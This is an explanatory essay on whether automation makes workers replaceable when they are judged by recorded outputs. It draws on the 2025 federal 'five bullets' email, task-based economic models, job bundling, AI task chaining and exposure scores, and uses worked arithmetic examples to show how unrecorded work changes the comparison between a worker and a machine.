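# Automation and replaceability when workers are judged by outputs that machines can produce

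## How can judging workers by output make them look replaceable?

Managers in large organisations see little of their employees' work directly. They rely on reports, counts of finished cases and database entries to decide whom to pay, promote or dismiss. Now that software can write many of the reports and finish many of the cases, managers also use these records to decide whether to keep a person in the job at all. If a machine can produce the same documents for less money, the person who used to write them looks replaceable, but whether they are depends on how much of their work the documents recorded.

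### The five-bullet email

On Saturday 22 February 2025 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the US government's human resources agency, sent the entire federal workforce an email titled "What did you do last week?" Employees had until the end of Monday to reply with about five bullet points. They were told to copy in their manager and leave out classified information, links and attachments. Elon Musk, who led the cost-cutting Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) initiative, announced the email on X and added, "Failure to respond will be taken as a resignation." OPM's email did not include that threat. In a statement in OPB's *Elon Musk says federal employees must either document their work* (2025), OPM spoke of an efficient and accountable workforce and said individual agencies would decide any next steps.

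On the Monday, NBC Bay Area's *DOGE will use AI to assess the responses of federal workers* reported a more ambitious plan. Three unnamed sources expected the replies to go into a large language model (LLM), an AI system that processes and generates text, which would determine whether each person's work was mission-critical. They said this was the reason for the ban on links and attachments. Musk denied it, writing "No LLM needed here," as Baio reported in *DOGE could use AI to assess federal employees's responses*, and described the email as a check that the employee had a pulse. By Musk's account any reply would pass, whereas the sources expected the content to decide whether the job was necessary.

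Officials later confirmed only a little of this. Scott Kupor, who became OPM's director in July 2025, said in an interview that month (FedScoop, *OPM's Scott Kupor*) that AI use on the replies had been "very light", probably some summarising, and that he doubted anyone had attempted a deep analysis. OPM had also forwarded replies to the agencies that wanted them. Kupor was two weeks into the job and mostly describing events before his time, so his account is weak evidence about what DOGE's staff intended in February. The OPM Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Office of Personnel Management's Government-Wide Email System* (2025) adds that a specialist's workstation ran scripts that sent the emails and analysed the responses. Neither source confirms that a model ever classified a job as unnecessary.

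The exercise went badly. The State and Defense Departments told staff not to answer, and OPM told agencies that replies were voluntary. By the White House's count, fewer than half of federal workers responded to the first email, as Megerian, Gomez Licon and Lee (2025) reported in *Federal workers start to get a new email demanding their accomplishments*. A second email a week later made the request weekly. By late March some replies were bouncing because OPM's mailbox was full, Steakin (2025) reported in *Tech issues hit DOGE's '5 things' email requirement for federal employees*. OPM formally ended the programme on 5 August. Kupor had by then called the processing of replies "very manual" and "not efficient", according to KSL's *Trump administration formally axes Elon Musk's 'five things' email*. OPM promised instead to support agencies' own performance management, including regular check-ins,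 according to FedScoop's *OPM officially sunsets 'five bullets' emails for federal workers*.

About 200 replies from OPM's own staff have since become public, after a nonprofit, Citizens for Constitutional Integrity, obtained them through a lawsuit. It estimates that some 2.9 million are outstanding across the government. SarkariForms' *'Political stunts' and 'efforts to humiliate'*, a repost of a 2026 Business Insider story, describes most of the released replies as plain summaries of the week, some brief and some long. One employee accounted for the day in hours and half-hours, including lunch. It is hard to see how a person or a model could tell from such lists which jobs the government needed. A reply's length might reflect how much time the employee had to write it, and even an indispensable employee might send a short one. NBC Bay Area reported that managers at the Environmental Protection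 Agency sent their staff sample answers, so some of what employees submitted may have reflected the managers' drafting.

### What a record holds and what it leaves out

The *output* of a claims handler at an insurance company is what the handler visibly delivers, such as decision letters, closed claims and a monthly report. The company also keeps a *measure*, a number or grade that stands for the handler's contribution, such as claims closed per week or an average quality score. Working in a digital system leaves *traces* that monitoring software can gather automatically, such as login times, call recordings and a log of which files the handler opened and when. *Unrecorded work* is any contribution that benefits the company but that none of its measures capture. For example, the handler notices that four unrelated claims involve the same garage and mentions it to a colleague in the fraud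 team. The handler also answers a new recruit's twenty questions a week, and calms an angry customer who would otherwise have filed a complaint that would have taken the company a day to handle.

Work can leave a trace and still go unrecorded in a company's measures. A recording of the call with the angry customer may sit on a server for years, but unless someone turns it into a grade or a count, the call doesn't affect the company's picture of the handler. Similarly, the bullet-point replies were outputs of a sort, but they would have become a measure only if a person or a model had graded them.

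### The inference in steps

The reasoning that leads from records to replacement is short:

1. The record shows what the worker contributes.
2. A machine can produce the same record for less.
3. So replacing the worker with the machine loses nothing.

The plan that NBC's sources described would have used a machine to judge jobs, and the sources did not say it would also do them. But the plan relied on the premise that a short document is enough to tell what a job is worth, and the argument that workers are replaceable starts from the same premise. To anyone who accepts it, a worker looks replaceable once a machine can produce the document for less money.

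Most public argument about AI and jobs concerns the claim that a machine can produce the same record as a worker. People can test that claim by comparing two sets of letters, and it becomes true of more kinds of work every year. The premise that the record shows the worker's whole contribution gets much less scrutiny, often because nobody states it, but the conclusion that the worker is replaceable depends on it. The second round of federal emails is a clear case where that premise fails. Megerian and colleagues quote its instruction that people whose work was entirely classified or sensitive should write, "All of my activities are sensitive." A machine can produce that sentence every week, but nobody would conclude from this that it can do an intelligence analyst's work.

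It helps to keep two ideas apart here. An *output match* occurs when a machine produces the recorded output at a quality that judges accept. *Replaceability* means that the organisation is no worse off, all costs and benefits counted, when a machine takes the person's place. (The definition takes the organisation's point of view. What the worker loses is a separate matter.)

A little arithmetic makes the gap between them visible. Let R be the yearly value of the handler's output, U the value of the handler's unrecorded work, and w the cost of employing the handler. Let R′ and U′ be the corresponding values for the machine, and m its full cost, including the time people spend checking and correcting it. The handler is replaceable if

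R′ + U′ − m ≥ R + U − w.

Suppose there is an output match, and treat R′ as equal to R. The condition then shrinks to

w − m ≥ U − U′.

The company gains from replacing the handler only if the saving exceeds the value of the unrecorded work that disappears. Suppose the handler costs $60,000 a year and the machine costs $20,000, a saving of $40,000, but the machine does none of the unrecorded work. The company gains $30,000 if that work was worth $10,000 and loses $30,000 if it was worth $70,000, yet its records look the same in both cases.

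The inference is sound when U is zero, and in some jobs U is close to zero. A company may also gain by replacing a worker with a machine that writes somewhat worse letters at a hundredth of the price. So an output match is neither sufficient nor necessary for replaceability. Some employees also do unrecorded harm, such as a handler who closes the most claims but bullies the rest of the office, and then the records understate the gain from replacement. The sum is also crude because it treats a job's parts as separable. The handler who spotted the suspicious garage may have done so only because they wrote all four letters. Economists' task models are meant to capture whether a machine can take over some tasks without damaging the others.

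### Why organisations judge by output anyway

Organisations rely on records that leave so much out partly because the alternative, watching people work, is expensive. Ouchi (1979), in *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms*, compared two departments in the parts division of a large company. The purchasing department bought about 100,000 different items a year with 22 employees, while the warehouse that stored and shipped them had about 1,400. Ouchi argued that purchasing needed fewer people because a supervisor there could check each decision against a simple test, the lowest cost among competing bids, whereas a warehouse foreman had to walk the floor, watch people, question them and correct them. The headcounts support this less than they seem to, since picking and packing takes many people however they are supervised, and managers were a slightly larger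 share of the purchasing staff (3 of 22) than of the warehouse's (about 150 of 1,400). The argument is still plausible because close supervision takes up managers' time. Ouchi adds that it also tends to offend people's sense of autonomy, so that they do only what they must and need still more supervision.

Ouchi distinguished *behaviour control*, where a supervisor checks how people work, from *output control*, where the supervisor checks what they produce. The first requires an understanding of how the work produces its result, and the second requires a way to measure that result. In a tin-can factory, the process is so well understood that a manager who sees every step done properly does not need to inspect the cans. Nobody can write down what makes a good buyer for a fashion boutique, but the shop can count sales, profit margins and leftover dresses. The Apollo moon programme allowed both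 kinds of control, and used hundreds of ground controllers to check every step because a single failure would be too damaging. A corporate research laboratory allows neither, since its managers do not know what steps lead to discoveries and may wait decades to learn which ones mattered. According to Ouchi, such places select people carefully, train them into shared values and then largely trust them.

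Ouchi grouped hospitals, schools and government agencies with the laboratory, and warned of eager young managers who see no controls in such places and start installing some. The federal email fits that description fairly well. But Ouchi illustrated his framework without testing it, and some government agencies do have output they can count, such as the passports a passport office issues.

Another reason is that senior managers are far from the work they judge. A team leader who sits beside the claims handler has some idea of the unrecorded work. An executive three levels up, comparing forty teams that do different things, has none, and needs a figure that all forty share. Sociologists call this *commensuration*, which *Commensuration as a Social Process* (Espeland and Stevens, 1998) defines as the comparison of different entities according to a common metric, and treats as a mode of power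 as well as a technique. "Cost per closed claim", for example, treats a person and a piece of software as two suppliers of the same thing, so whoever chooses that metric settles much of the argument before anyone compares the two.

Numbers are also easier to defend than opinions. Porter (1996), in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity*, which draws on his book *Trust in Numbers* (1995, reissued 2020), calls quantification a "technology of distance" and argues that officials turn to rule-bound figures when others distrust them. His main example is the US Army Corps of Engineers. A 1936 law required the Corps to find that a flood-control project's benefits exceeded its costs before construction could begin. Electricity companies and railways attacked its figures in Congress. The Bureau of Reclamation, a rival agency, used its own methods and reached contradictory results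 about a dam on the Kings River in California, and the two agencies fought over it for more than a decade. Uniform rules of calculation came to seem the only way to prevent such fights. On this reading, the engineers relied on calculation because others challenged their judgement, and officials who faced no such challenges would have had less need for it.

A manager who has to cut jobs can similarly be challenged by unions, courts, shareholders and the people dismissed. "The software closes a claim for a tenth of the cost" is easier to defend than "I think we could manage without her". Unfortunately, a colleague who wants to keep the handler can offer only a judgement about the garage and the twenty questions a week, which will sound like special pleading.

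### The case for output measures

The best argument for measures, though, is that they guard against special pleading, which is a real problem. A boss who promotes on general impressions can promote friends. In an interview, Triple Canopy's *The Greatest Number*, Porter says rule-bound numbers enforce "a kind of equality" because nobody gets special treatment. Measures can also reward results over presence. Kupor, the official who shut down the five-bullet exercise, told FedScoop that he wanted young federal employees to be promoted for doing a great job rather than according to tenure. Output control also leaves people some freedom. The boutique's buyers can work however they like so long as the dresses sell, a freedom the factory hand doesn't have.

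These are good arguments for using output to compare people with other people, even allowing for the ways people distort their work once pay depends on a count. Two claims handlers in one office probably both answer the recruit's questions and notice odd invoices. A count of closed claims leaves that work out, but it may still rank the handlers tolerably well because the omission is about the same for each. In the notation above, U − U′ is near zero. If one of the handlers is compared with a machine instead, the difference may be the whole of U. A company can therefore run a fair bonus scheme on its claims figures for years and still go wrong the first time it uses them to choose between a handler and a machine.

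## When does automating tasks replace a worker?

Machines usually take over a claims handler's job one task at a time. A *task* is a unit of work that an employer can assign to a person or a machine, such as checking whether a policy covers a burst pipe or drafting the decision letter. *Automation* means giving a machine a task that a person did before. Economists have a well-developed model of how automation affects the demand for workers in general, but it is much less useful for predicting what happens to one job, because it ignores why the job's tasks are grouped together.

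### Tasks on a line

According to *Tasks At Work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025), the first systematic study of inequality to use tasks was published by Autor, Levy and Murnane in 2003. They argued that computers replace people in routine clerical and manual work, because programmers can reduce it to step-by-step instructions, but help people whose work is solving problems and communicating about complicated things. Language models have since blurred the boundary between these kinds of work, because they can draft a letter without anyone having written down the steps.

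In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) place all the tasks that go into a product on a line from N − 1 to N, ordered by how well people do them compared with machines. People have the greatest advantage at N, the newest task. Machines can do any task up to a threshold, I, and only people can do the tasks beyond it. Automation moves I to the right. An invention that creates new work for people moves N to the right, and because the line always has a length of one, the oldest task drops off the left end.

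Labour's *task content* is the share of tasks that people do, adjusted for how productive people and machines are at them. Its formula depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily producers shift from one task to another as relative costs change. When σ is one, each task takes a fixed share of spending, and labour's task content is N − I, the unadjusted share of tasks that people do. This is also labour's share of income.

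Suppose an industry has value added (what it earns after paying its suppliers) of $100 million a year, with N = 1 and I = 0.4. Labour's share is 0.6, so workers receive $60 million. If I rises to 0.5, their share drops to 0.5 and their pay to $50 million. This is the *displacement effect*. The *productivity effect* offsets it, because cheaper production lets the industry sell more, which raises demand for workers in the tasks that machines have not taken over. If value added grew to $120 million, pay would return to $60 million. New work can also restore pay, through the *reinstatement effect*. If N rises to 1.1, labour's share returns to 1.1 − 0.5 = 0.6.

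As horse-powered reapers and harvesters spread through American farming between about 1850 and 1870, labour's share of agricultural income fell from 33% to 17%. Meanwhile, factories and offices created new kinds of job, and labour's share in industry rose from 47% in 1850 to 55% by 1890. For more recent decades, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that displacement of workers by automation reduced US labour demand by 0.48% a year from 1947 to 1987, while reinstatement through new kinds of work added 0.47%. From 1987 to 2017, displacement rose to 0.7% a year and reinstatement fell to 0.35%. They inferred both effects from changes in each industry's labour share, counting any fall that wages and capital costs could not explain as displacement. That works if markets are competitive, but if a company gained the power to hold down pay, the resulting fall in labour's share could be mistaken for the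 effect of automation.

Automation hurts some groups of workers more than others. Acemoglu and colleagues compared 500 groups of US workers between 1980 and 2016 and found that when a group lost 10% of its tasks to automation, its wages fell by 12% relative to other groups.

### Machines that are only slightly cheaper

In the example above, value added had to grow by a fifth to make up for displacement. Whether it grows that much depends largely on how much cheaper the machines are than the workers. With σ equal to one, the cost of a unit of output is a geometric average of the costs of its tasks. If machines do the newly automated tenth of the tasks for 95% of what the workers cost, the unit cost is multiplied by 0.95 to the power 0.1, a fall of about half a percent. Customers are unlikely to respond to a half-percent price cut by spending a fifth more. If the machines do the same tasks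 for a tenth of what the workers cost, the displacement is the same but the unit cost falls by about 21%, and a price cut that large might well bring in the extra business.

Acemoglu and Restrepo call automation that is barely cheaper than the workers it replaces "so-so technologies", and argue that these threaten jobs more than brilliant technologies do. One of their examples is automated customer service, which has displaced staff but, they think, has not raised productivity much. They give no figures for this example.

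So-so automation is also the kind of replacement an employer can most easily misjudge. A company that replaces $1 million of wages with $950,000 of software saves only $50,000, so it loses money if the workers also did unrecorded work worth more than $50,000 that the software doesn't do.

### Strong and weak bundles

The line doesn't show which worker does which task. An industry could automate a tenth of its tasks by eliminating one job in ten or by removing a tenth of the work from every job, and N − I would be the same in both cases.

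A *job bundle* is the set of tasks that make up a job. It is weak if an employer can separate the tasks cheaply and strong if separating them is costly. In *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, Garicano, Li and Wu (2026) model a job with two tasks, where AI can either help the worker with one task or do it alone and leave the worker the other. In a weak bundle, AI takes over the task and the job narrows. Machines then replace labour in the usual way if demand for the product is inelastic enough, meaning that lower prices bring in few extra sales. In a strong bundle, the worker keeps both tasks and does one of them better with AI's help. AI might be able to do the same tasks in both cases.

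In Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*, Garicano identifies unpredictable demand as one cause of a strong bundle of tasks. A customer may call about a bug that turns out to be a much harder problem with the account, so the company cannot know in advance whether to route the call to a machine or a person. Wu spent time with a customer service firm in Hangzhou that had used a specialised AI model for two years and still needed human agents to recognise what customers were not saying outright. A senior manager there said that separating those moments from routine work would mean switching frequently between AI and people, and that "the coordination cost would be too high."

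Bundles of tasks are also stronger when doing one task makes a worker better at another. A radiologist who has spoken with the patient reads the scan better than one who sees only the image. Similarly, an insurer that automates a claims handler's letters may also lose the tip-off about the garage without intending to.

Garicano's remaining cause is joint output. The economists Alchian and Demsetz pointed out that when several contributors produce something together, it is hard to measure what each added. Garicano applies this to blame. If AI drafts a document and a person signs it, banks and regulators will want somebody to hold responsible when it is wrong. But difficulty of measurement and the need for someone to blame are separate arguments, and only the second clearly protects the worker. A rule that a qualified person must sign keeps a person in the job for as long as the rule lasts.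 But if nobody can measure the contributions separately, the employer cannot see what the person adds, and a manager looking for savings may conclude that the person adds nothing.

Much of the travel agent's bundle of tasks was weak, because customers could search for flights and book hotels online without losing much. Garicano reports that travel agents' employment is now more than 60% below its dot-com peak. The agents who stayed moved towards planning fees and luxury trips. Average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87% of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99% in 2025. Garicano concludes that the remaining agents earn more because machines took the weak part of the job. That may be so, but the average would also rise if the lowest-paid agents left. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, the economist Gans describes a mechanism from Autor and Thompson that fits both the fall in employment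 and the rise in earnings. When software removes the easy tasks, the remaining job demands more expertise, so fewer people qualify for it and those who do can earn more.

Accountants and bookkeeping clerks both work with ledgers, but their job prospects differ. In 2013 Frey and Osborne put the probability of automation for accountants and auditors at 94%, but about a decade later the US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 1.6 million of them, with median pay of $81,680, and projected 5% growth through 2034. It projected a 6% decline for bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks. Garicano's explanation is that recording and reconciling transactions is easy to separate from other work, whereas an accountant also interprets tax law for a particular client, signs the audit and bears the legal risk.

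This is plausible but weakly tested. The bureau's figures for 2034 are projections, and it is easy to call a bundle strong once the job has survived. The evidence would be more convincing if someone had sorted occupations into strong and weak bundles before looking at employment.

A strong bundle may not stay strong. According to notes on a talk from Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance, the real threat in Garicano's model is unbundling. If coordination becomes cheap, AI does more of the tasks and "only shells of jobs remain". *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) presents a model in which bundling can preserve the most expert job but eliminate the job of the less expert worker who used to do the automated task. For instance, an accountant who can reconcile the ledger with software may no longer need a clerk to do it.

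### Jobs where one weak step spoils the whole

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, study jobs in which the quality of each task multiplies the value of the others. The name comes from the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, by way of a 1993 model by Michael Kremer. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, sets out the arithmetic. A worker spreads h hours evenly over n tasks and does each with quality ah/n, where a is the worker's productivity. Output is all the qualities multiplied together, (ah/n)ⁿ. If machines take k of the tasks and do them at quality θ, the worker can spread the same hours over the n − k tasks that remain, and output becomes

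θᵏ × (ah/(n − k))ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

Suppose a job has four tasks, the worker does each at quality 1, and output is the product of the four qualities. A machine takes over one task and does it at quality 0.8. The worker now has a third more time for each of the other three and raises their quality to 4/3, so output rises from 1 to 0.8 × (4/3)³, or about 1.9. Output rises as long as the machine's quality is above 0.42, so a machine that is clearly worse than the worker at its task can still make the worker more productive. Gans and Goldfarb therefore expect measures that add up the tasks AI can do to overstate displacement in such jobs.

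The near-doubling assumes that a third more time makes work a third better, which is generous. A handler who already writes adequate letters won't improve them much by spending another ten minutes on each. Because the qualities of the tasks are multiplied, a poor machine can also reduce output. If the machine's quality were 0.3, output would fall to 0.7, even after the worker had put the extra time into the other tasks.

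When each worker produces more, an employer may keep fewer workers. Imas imagines a firm whose ten workers each make one calculator a day. If each becomes able to make ten, and customers still want only ten calculators a day, the firm needs one worker. If lower prices bring in enough new customers, the firm hires more workers instead. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has said that people whose jobs are 90% automated would all do the remaining 10%. Gans questions this for the same reason. Lawyers might find plenty of new work advising clients on strategy, or there might be less legal work and fewer lawyers.

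The number of tasks in a job also matters, since an employer saves the whole wage only by automating the last one. A company that spends $10 million to automate one task must keep paying the worker if nineteen other tasks still need a person, but it can eliminate the position if that task was the only one left. Imas therefore worries more about long-haul truck drivers, who mostly drive, than about management consultants, who do seven or eight different things. It also follows that a long period of automation without harm to workers is weak evidence about what later automation will do. The working paper *Workflows and Automation* reaches a similar result by starting instead from the fact that people get better at one task by doing related ones. In its model, automating the first few tasks in a related group barely changes output, because workers keep doing some of the automated tasks to stay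 good at the rest. Automating the remaining tasks raises output more.

### Chains of automated steps

A person usually has to check what AI produces, and checking takes time. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) build a model around *verification cost*, the cost of finding out whether a piece of work is good. A worker checks the result when AI does a single step of a process, but checks only the last result when AI does several steps in a row (a "chain"). A firm may therefore gain by giving AI a step that a person would do more cheaply.

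The example has three steps, and the table treats its units of time as minutes. When an attempt fails, AI tries again and the worker checks again, so the expected time with AI is the time for one check divided by the chance that an attempt succeeds.

| Step | Time by hand | Time to prompt and check one AI attempt | Chance that AI succeeds | Expected time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
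| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

Someone comparing the options step by step would do steps 1 and 2 by hand and give AI only step 3, which takes 25 + 6 + 4.4 = 35.4 minutes. If AI does all three as a chain, the chance that every step succeeds is 0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9, or about 26%. The worker therefore needs about 3.9 attempts on average, at four minutes each, or 15.6 minutes. The chain takes less than half the time, even though AI fails at step 2 in seven out of ten attempts.

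This depends on the worker catching every failure by looking at the final result, including mistakes that AI made two steps earlier. Since about three attempts in four fail, more than a fifth of the accepted work would be faulty if the worker missed one failure in ten. The expected time would drop to about 12 minutes because the worker would accept results sooner. A company that counted only finished cases would mistake careless checking for a gain in productivity.

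The order of the steps matters too. Demirer and colleagues give an example with four steps, two that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. If the good and bad steps alternate, it isn't worth chaining any together, and the worker does all four by hand in 28 minutes. If the two good steps are next to each other, AI does both with a single check, and the total falls to about 24 minutes. An earlier version of the paper contrasts lecturing with tutoring. A lecturer could hand over the research, slides and examples as one block, whereas a tutor does the same kinds of work in between diagnosing what a student has misunderstood.

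The evidence that AI takes on tasks in chains is suggestive but only correlational, as Demirer and colleagues acknowledge. Using data on what people do with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, they found that AI was 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to do a task if it also did the task next to it, after accounting for differences between types of work. In 525 groups of business activities whose order practitioners had written down, AI did less of the work when the steps suited to AI were scattered through the sequence. They found no clear relationship across 872 occupations, but there they relied on a language model to guess the order of the tasks.

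Strong bundles look less safe when tasks form a chain, because the cost of handing work over is a reason to keep the tasks together but not a reason to keep them with a person. In Demirer and colleagues' example, a professor wipes the board because finding someone cheaper in the middle of a lecture would cost more than it saved. While AI is very bad at some part of a bundle, the cheapest arrangement may be to leave all of it with the worker. Once AI is reliable enough across the whole sequence, the same switching cost becomes a reason to give it everything, including steps that the worker still does better. A strong bundle may therefore delay replacement and then make it more abrupt.

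### How exposure scores are built

Much of the public discussion of AI and jobs relies on *exposure*, an estimate of the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. The best-known scores come from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou et al., 2023), whose method Lund, Euyang and colleagues review in *AI Exposure Scores* (2026). Human raters and the language model GPT-4 read task descriptions from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database of occupations, and judged whether access to such a model would at least halve the time a task takes without lowering its quality. By this measure, 80% of US workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% had at least half.

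A task scores 1 if a general-purpose AI system could achieve this saving by itself, one half if the saving would need additional software or the ability to interpret images, and 0 if the system could not achieve it. The occupation's exposure is the average of these scores, which newer measures weight by the time each task takes. If an occupation spends 40% of its time on tasks that score 1, 30% on tasks that would need extra software, and 30% on tasks that score 0, its exposure is 0.4 + 0.15 = 0.55. It would be 0.7 if the tasks needing extra software scored 1, and 0.4 if they scored 0. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) show in *Who Counts as Exposed?* that the choice of score for these tasks, which no data can settle, determines whether more or fewer workers count as exposed under their index than under the 2023 scores.

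Their index, from November 2026, covers 18,796 pairs of occupations and tasks. Seven language models rate each pair, assuming a current AI system that can browse the web and use office software. In the fullest version, the models also receive relevant news and research, and they must split the task into parts and base the rating on the part that takes the most time. This should improve on GPT-4's unaided ratings from 2023. But ratings can still depend heavily on which model produces them. Lund and colleagues describe a study by Yin and co-authors that gave the 2023 questions to three newer models and found that average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6. The ratings differed most for supervisors and for occupations that combine mental and physical work.

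Another approach is to count what people already use AI for, as Anthropic researchers Massenkoff and McCrory do with conversations and other traffic from Claude. As Mouchel and colleagues explain, a task scores above zero in this measure only if it appears at least 100 times and the 2023 ratings had already classed it as feasible. The measure therefore misses any task that those ratings wrongly ruled out. A task may also score zero because people do it with another company's AI.

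Agreement between exposure measures is weaker evidence than it might seem. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) compares the 2023 scores with an index based on the abilities an occupation requires, and notes that both draw on O*NET and that neither measures deployment or job loss. Most other exposure measures also rely on O*NET, according to the review *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025).

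O*NET's task lists are records of work with gaps much like those in a federal employee's five bullet points. They do not give the order of the tasks, so Demirer and colleagues had to generate one. Gans observes that such a list records what workers do but not why those tasks form one job. Eloundou and co-authors warned that the lists might systematically omit skills that a job tacitly requires, and wrote that if tasks misrepresent how people work, their analysis "would largely be invalidated". A list for claims handlers might well include referring suspicious claims to an investigator, but it would not show that handlers find such claims while doing their other tasks. An insurer could learn that by following a few claims from start to finish, but not from the occupation's exposure score.

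## What goes wrong when the measured part of a job stands for the whole?

If a company relies only on its records to compare a worker with a machine, it can dismiss someone it should have kept or turn down a machine it should have bought. Both mistakes come from leaving out what the records don't measure, and managing people by those records can make things worse.

### The missing term

The calculation for the claims handler assumed that the machine's output was worth as much as the person's. If it isn't, a company that goes by its records will look at the machine's lead, L. This is the machine's measured value minus its cost, less the same figure for the person. U and U′ are again the unrecorded value of the person and the machine, so the company gains from the switch only if L is greater than U − U′. If L is positive but smaller than U − U′, the machine looks better in the records, but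 switching to it leaves the company worse off.

A support agent at a software company might close 12,000 tickets (customer requests) a year, each worth $6 to the company, and cost $60,000. The agent also does unrecorded work worth $25,000, such as warning the engineers about a new bug or talking a customer out of cancelling. A machine would do $66,000 worth of recorded work for $40,000, but none of the unrecorded work. On the records, the agent nets the company $72,000 − $60,000 = $12,000 and the machine $66,000 − $40,000 = $26,000, so replacing the agent appears to gain $14,000. But the company would also lose the $25,000 of unrecorded work, leaving it $11,000 a year worse off.

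To make the right decision, the company only needs to know whether the unrecorded work is worth more than $14,000, or about $1.17 per ticket. The agent's team leader may well know.

Leaving out unmeasured work can also count against a machine. Suppose a different machine costs $40,000 and does only $50,000 worth of measured work. It is $2,000 behind the agent on the records, so the company turns it down. But it answers within seconds at three in the morning, which keeps customers worth $30,000 a year and doesn't show up in a ticket count. That is $5,000 more than the agent's unrecorded work is worth, so the machine was $3,000 ahead overall. Anyone who defends a worker by listing what the measures leave out should therefore do the same for the machine. The company selling the machine has probably made such a list already, but the worker has no sales team to make one.

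### A quota that justifies the replacement

Suppose the company keeps the agent but sets a quota of 12,600 tickets, 5% more than before. The agent meets it by cutting back on everything else, and the value of the unrecorded work falls from $25,000 to $5,000.

| | Agent | Agent under the quota | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured value | $72,000 | $75,600 | $66,000 |
| Cost | $60,000 | $60,000 | $40,000 |
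| **Measured value minus cost** | $12,000 | $15,600 | $26,000 |
| Unrecorded value | $25,000 | $5,000 | $0 |
| **Full value minus cost** | $37,000 | $20,600 | $26,000 |

The records show a gain of $3,600 from the quota, although the agent's full contribution has fallen by $16,400. If the company now compares the agent with the machine and counts everything, the machine contributes $5,400 more. Replacing the agent is now the right decision, but the company ends up with $26,000 a year from a position that used to bring in $37,000.

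An honest audit can therefore come too late. An auditor who watched the agent work under the quota would correctly conclude that the company would lose little by replacing the agent. The company should instead compare the machine with the best version of the job it could offer, which here is the job without the quota. But removing the quota may not restore that job, because an agent who hasn't spoken to the engineers for two years may no longer know whom to warn.

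The quota can also make comparisons between agents unfair when some do more unrecorded work than others, because that work takes time away from tickets. Suppose one agent keeps warning the engineers and closes 12,000 tickets, while a colleague stops warning them and closes 12,600. Judged by tickets, the colleague seems to be worth $3,600 more to the company, but is worth $16,400 less once the missing warnings are counted. A company that dismisses its slowest agents first may therefore lose most of its unrecorded work.

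### Why effort moves to what the employer rewards

The standard explanation for the agent's response comes from incentive theory. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) asked why so many employers pay fixed wages even when they have good measures of output. In earlier models, incentive pay made people work harder but exposed them to bad luck. Holmstrom and Milgrom pointed out that when a job has several duties, pay also affects how people divide their attention among them.

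In the simplest version of the model, a worker divides attention between a task that the employer can measure and one that it can't. How tired the worker gets depends only on the total amount of work. People don't mind working up to a point, so a worker on a fixed wage will put in a reasonable day and divide it however the employer asks. If the employer adds a bonus for the measured task, the worker can earn more with no extra effort by moving time from the unmeasured task, and so moves every hour. If the whole job is worthless without the unmeasured task, the employer does best by paying no bonus.

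Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why home renovation contracts seldom include a clause rewarding the builder for finishing on time, even though delays are common and unpleasant and the clause would be easy to write. A builder could meet the deadline by neglecting details that the homeowner would struggle to specify in a contract. Such clauses are common in commercial construction, where the work is more standardised and buyers can specify and check its quality.

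Real workers rarely drop a duty altogether. In a more general version of the model, extra effort on the measured task displaces only some effort on the unmeasured one. If the measure is accurate, the best bonus for a unit of measured effort is

α = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂/C₂₂).

B₁ is the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured task, and B₂ is the same for the unmeasured task. The fraction, which comes from the worker's cost of effort, is the amount of unmeasured effort the worker drops for each unit of measured effort added. So the employer should pay what the extra measured work is worth, minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces.

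In the support agent's case, 600 extra tickets displaced $20,000 of unrecorded work, or about $33 for each ticket worth $6. The formula then gives a bonus of minus $27, which means that the company would do better to pay the agent to close fewer tickets. If each extra ticket displaced only $2 of other work, a bonus of $4 would be right. The fraction can even be negative. An agent who handles more tickets may get to know the product's faults and find it easier to warn the engineers about them, and the bonus should then be above $6. The ticket count looks the same in all these cases. (A quota is not a bonus, but an agent at risk of missing one has a similar reason to take time from other work.)

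The model also suggests which jobs are salaried. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite studies of the electronic components industry, where firms sold through their own staff in some districts and through independent representatives in others. The best predictor of whether a firm used its own staff was how hard managers thought it was to measure each person's sales. If that is typical, employers pay salaries partly because they can't measure the work well. An employer that later judges salaried workers by output would be using output measures in the jobs where they are least reliable.

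Holmstrom and Milgrom propose redesigning jobs so that one worker does the easily measured tasks and another does the rest. The employer can then pay the first worker by results without harming the other work. At the software company, one agent would only close tickets, while a colleague would deal with engineers and unhappy customers. The first job would include almost no unrecorded work, so a machine could take it over with little hidden loss. The remedy fails in a strong job bundle, since the colleague who no longer reads the tickets will have trouble spotting the bugs.

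### How strong the effect is in practice

The theory is hard to test because a researcher has to measure quality that the employer doesn't observe. Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2013), in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, measured it in five Chinese factories that made clocks, alarms and GPS devices. The factories inspected products lightly and did not trace faults to individual workers. The researchers offered 126 workers a bonus for quantity and secretly hired inspectors to check every unit and record who had made it.

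The bonus raised output by 50.1% and the defect rate by 97.2% among workers on a flat hourly wage. Among workers already on piece rates, output rose by only 4.9% and the defect rate did not change significantly. Hong and colleagues think the bonus had little effect on piece-rate workers because they were already producing nearly as much as they could. These results fit the theory, but the near-doubling of the defect rate may be less alarming than it sounds. If 1% of the clocks had been faulty before the bonus, about 2% would be faulty afterwards, and the factory would still make almost 50% more good clocks. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much a faulty clock costs the factory.

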